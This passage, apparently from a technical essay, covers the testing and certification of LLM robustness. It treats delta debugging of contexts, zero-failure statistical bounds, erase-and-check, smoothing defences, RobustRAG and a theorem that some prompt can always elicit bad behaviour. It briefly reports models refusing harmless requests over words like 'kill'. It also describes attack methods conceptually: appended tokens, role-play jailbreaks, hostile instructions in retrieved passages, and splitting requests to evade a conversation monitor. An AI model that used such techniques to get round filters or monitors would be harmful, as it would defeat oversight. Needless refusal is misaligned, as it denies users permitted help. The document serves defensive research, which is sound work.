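The problem is harder to notice if another segment cancels the mask. If segment 2 says that the warning is out of date, the full context fails again. Delta debugging then takes 18 tests and returns segments 3 and 7, as before. Those two segments cause the failure on their own, but not in an office that has the warning without the message cancelling it. The result doesn't show that segments 2 and 5 matter.

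To find a mask, the tester can keep segments 3 and 7 and look for the smallest removal that brings the failure back. Without the cancelling message, removing segments 1, 2 and 4 changes nothing, but removing segments 5, 6 and 8 restores the failure, as does removing segment 5 alone.

The shortened input may also fail for a different reason from the original. When Zeller and Hildebrandt counted any crash of a text-formatting program as a failure, the search reduced 1,000 random characters to 2. When they required the crash to occur at the same place in the program as the original, 60 characters remained. Similarly, a search whose judge accepts any harmful response can end with a different failure from the original.

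### Shrinking the context of a random model

Delta debugging requires each test to give a definite answer, but a model may fail in only some runs. Suppose segments 3 and 7 together cause the failure in 40% of runs, with or without the other segments. The search above has to detect the failure in four inputs. With one run per input, it would miss at least one of them 97% of the time.

More runs help, but the tester also needs a threshold, because other inputs may occasionally fail. If their failure rate is 5%, the tester could run each input 20 times and count it as failing if at least four runs fail. Each test would then be wrong about 1.6% of the time, and a 16-test search would contain at least one error about 23% of the time. With 30 runs per input and a threshold of six, the chance of an error in the search falls to about 6%, but the search takes 480 runs. The tester then needs fresh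 runs of the final input, because the search selected it for failing.

The threshold can also determine whether a segment is kept. If removing a segment lowers the failure rate from 40% to 25%, the segment contributes to the failure but may not be necessary for it. A strict threshold would keep the segment, while a lenient one would drop it.

Recent work applies delta debugging to language models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses it to cut the number of worked examples in a prompt. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses it to shorten the descriptions that help an agent choose among its skills, and explicitly assumes monotonicity. Under that assumption, if no single segment can be removed, no group of segments can be removed either. Without it, removing two segments together might leave a smaller input that still works, even if removing either one alone does not.

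In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for short phrases that make a model refuse harmless requests. In one example, the search traced a refusal to the word "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process, and the model answered when "terminate" replaced it. The team then put such phrases into new, harmless prompts. The refusal rate on these prompts, averaged across six models, was 19.3% higher than on existing sets of harmless prompts. This tests whether the phrases still cause refusals in longer inputs.

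Context attribution estimates how much each part of a context contributed to an output. One method deletes random sets of segments and compares the failure rates with and without each segment. Suppose the failure always occurs when segments 3 and 7 are present and 5 is absent, and each segment has a 50% chance of being kept. Segments 3 and 7 then each raise the average failure rate by 25 percentage points, and segment 5 lowers it by 25. These scores reveal that segment 5 prevents the failure, which the shortened input does not. But they don't show that segments 3 and 7 cause the failure only together, and they may change if the context contains an additional segment.

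### Zero failures in 300 runs

Random sampling can support a conclusion about untested inputs without assuming monotonicity. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 runs rises to about 1.2%.

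The runs must be independent draws from the contexts the conclusion covers. Ten runs in each of 30 randomly chosen offices are not equivalent to one run in each of 300. If the assistant always fails in some offices and never in others, the ten runs in each office count as one, and the bound is about 9.5%.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of contexts that the tester sampled. Suppose 1 office in 500 has an archive that makes the assistant fail every time. A random sample of 300 offices would miss all such offices 55% of the time. The overall failure rate would be only 0.2%, so the bound of 1% would be correct, but it would not hold for an office with that archive.

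The tester can extend the bound on the failure rate to a new mixture of contexts by limiting how much the mixture changes. If no context becomes more than w times as common as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w. For example, if w is 2, a 1% bound becomes 2%. If the new mixture includes contexts that could not have appeared in the sample, such as output from a new tool, no finite w exists and the old runs give no bound.

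### A certificate for added tokens

A certificate is a proof that a result holds for every input in a defined set, including ones an attacker has yet to invent. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a method called erase-and-check for harmful prompts with extra tokens at the end:

1. Choose the largest number of tokens to erase, d.
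2. Give the whole prompt to a safety filter, a program that labels text as safe or harmful.
3. Erase the last token and check again, then the last two, and so on up to d.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version.

Suppose an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request and d is 20. One of the 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the method also flags the longer prompt. Adding up to d tokens therefore can't hide a request that the filter would otherwise catch.

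The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts with nothing added. This was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a smaller, specially trained classifier on 120 test prompts. With d = 20, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of safe prompts.

The number of checks depends on where the extra tokens can be. For a 50-token prompt and d = 20, tokens at the end require 21 checks. A single block anywhere in the prompt requires about 800, and scattered tokens require about 100 trillion. With the small classifier, allowing for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and allowing for six took 28 seconds.

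The proof also assumes that a recognisable harmful request remains after the extra tokens are erased. The office assistant's email is harmless, so the filter has nothing to detect, even though the assistant may send the file to outsiders. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested fluent attacks such as role-play, in which no separate block of text carries the attack. Their success rate was the same however many tokens erase-and-check erased. The certificate doesn't cover such prompts, so this result doesn't contradict it.

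Other certificates use a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM changes random characters in each copy. Its original proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attack success rates instead decline gradually, and bases its guarantee on the probability that the attack fails.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, leave the system prompt intact but hide random tokens from the user's message in each copy of the prompt. Suppose each copy shows 10 of the message's 100 tokens and an attacker has altered three of the 100. About 73% of copies then contain no altered token. If 90% of copies would have led to a refusal before the attack, at least 63% still will, so the majority result is still a refusal.

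However, Cheng and colleagues' condition is too weak to guarantee this. It would certify a message with nine altered tokens when 70% of the copies had originally led to a refusal. About 63% of the copies would contain at least one altered token, enough to reverse the majority. The team also found that the success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, a result that does not depend on the proof. The method requires many model calls per prompt and extra training so that the model can interpret incomplete messages.

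### A certificate for corrupted documents

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG for systems in which an attacker controls a few of the retrieved passages. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten passages.
2. Have the model answer the question ten times, reading one passage each time.
3. Choose the answer with the most votes.

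To certify an answer against one corrupted passage, the tester removes the lowest-ranked passage, which the attacker's passage would displace, and counts the other nine votes. If six support one answer and two support the runner-up, the attacker's passage can at most narrow the vote to six to three. In general, the answer is safe if its lead exceeds the number of corrupted passages.

Written answers need a different kind of vote because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. Another adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token, so no single passage can have much influence.

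On 100 short-answer questions about current events, the keyword version with Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly without an attack. It answered 72% correctly when one passage contained hostile instructions, but Xiang and colleagues could certify only 38%. That 38% is the minimum under any possible attack, whereas the 72% was measured under just one. The minimum applies only to these 100 questions, and for new questions of the same kind, sampling error gives a range of about 29% to 48%.

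RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It gives no guarantee when half the passages are corrupt, and its proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. This assumption often fails on real servers, even at temperature 0.

Reading passages separately and taking a vote also works best when each passage can answer the question alone. If only one of ten archived messages warns about the mailing list, the office assistant will see the warning in one of its ten readings, and the other nine will outvote it, just as they would outvote a single bad document. Reading passages in groups of three avoided a loss of accuracy in one of Xiang and colleagues' tests, but lowered the certified accuracy.

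*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) has a second model look for contradictions between documents, then keeps the largest set that contains none. This lets the main model combine information from several documents, but ten documents require 45 pairwise comparisons. *PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far false passages can change the meaning of an answer. It mainly addresses false information, not hostile instructions.

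### Behaviours that some prompt can always elicit

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result in the opposite direction. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model reads a prompt. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts weight towards P₋. If α is above zero and the sources remain different enough, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋. A prompt of this length, in sentences, is enough:

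(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Here β is the smallest average amount by which a sentence from P₋ shifts the log-odds towards P₋, and ε is how close the model's behaviour score must come to that of P₋. Suppose P₋ starts with a weight α of one in a million, and β is 2. The log-odds start at −13.8, reach about zero after seven sentences, and reach 6.2 after ten, which gives P₋ 99.8% of the weight. If training made α a thousand times smaller, reaching the same log-odds would take only three or four more sentences.

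A safety instruction at the start increases the prompt length needed to trigger a failure, roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. The model's own good replies in a conversation have a similar effect. If the assumptions hold, these additions can mask a failure for shorter prompts, but some longer prompt would still trigger it.

The assumption that the model's text distribution is a mixture of two sources, P₋ and P₊, is weak, because any text distribution can be written as a mixture. The other assumptions are stronger, because P₋ must behave badly after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. About three sentences of text from this copy made the original model misbehave, and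 it took about one sentence more when the model had a standard safety instruction. These results fit the theory but do not show that the assumptions hold for other models or more serious failures.

The theorem also has practical limits. It shows that a harmful prompt exists, but not that anyone will send it, and the prompt may be longer than the system accepts. It covers only the model, so a separate filter may still block the prompt or the response. The theorem is consistent with the certificates above because they limit what an attacker can add, while the theorem allows the prompt to be as long as necessary.

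### Additions that depend on the model's outputs

Most certificates cover a set of inputs defined before the model starts, such as all prompts with up to 20 extra tokens. In an agent, one token added by an attacker can change the first search, and every later document may then be different, which changes thousands of other tokens.

A chain of certificates could work if each one guaranteed exactly the same output. If the first search query were certified, the second search would start from the same point as before, and so on. But if 38% of steps had a certificate and the steps were independent, only about 5% of three-step runs would be certified at every step. A guarantee only that failure is unlikely also weakens with each step. If the failure rate is at most 1% at every step, whatever happened before, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure in a 50-step run is 1 − 0.99^50,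 or about 40%.

Programs that monitor a whole conversation also depend on assumptions. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm after each turn. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if harmful conversations look more suspicious than ordinary ones as they proceed. Attackers can break this assumption by splitting a request into harmless-looking questions, and the monitor missed 87.9% of successful attacks. The team chose the rule for adding up the evidence, so a different rule might do better.

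The zero-failure bound also covers additions that depend on the model's output, such as tool results and user replies, if each of the 300 runs is a complete live run. It holds only while the tools and users behave as they did in the test, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes tactics afterward.

A rule in ordinary software can avoid the problem by limiting what the model can do. If the mail server blocks every confidential file addressed to an outsider, the office assistant can't send one through that server, whatever it has read. The tester no longer has to predict the model's behaviour in every context, but must check that the server correctly identifies confidential files and outside addresses, and that the assistant has no other way to send those files to outsiders.
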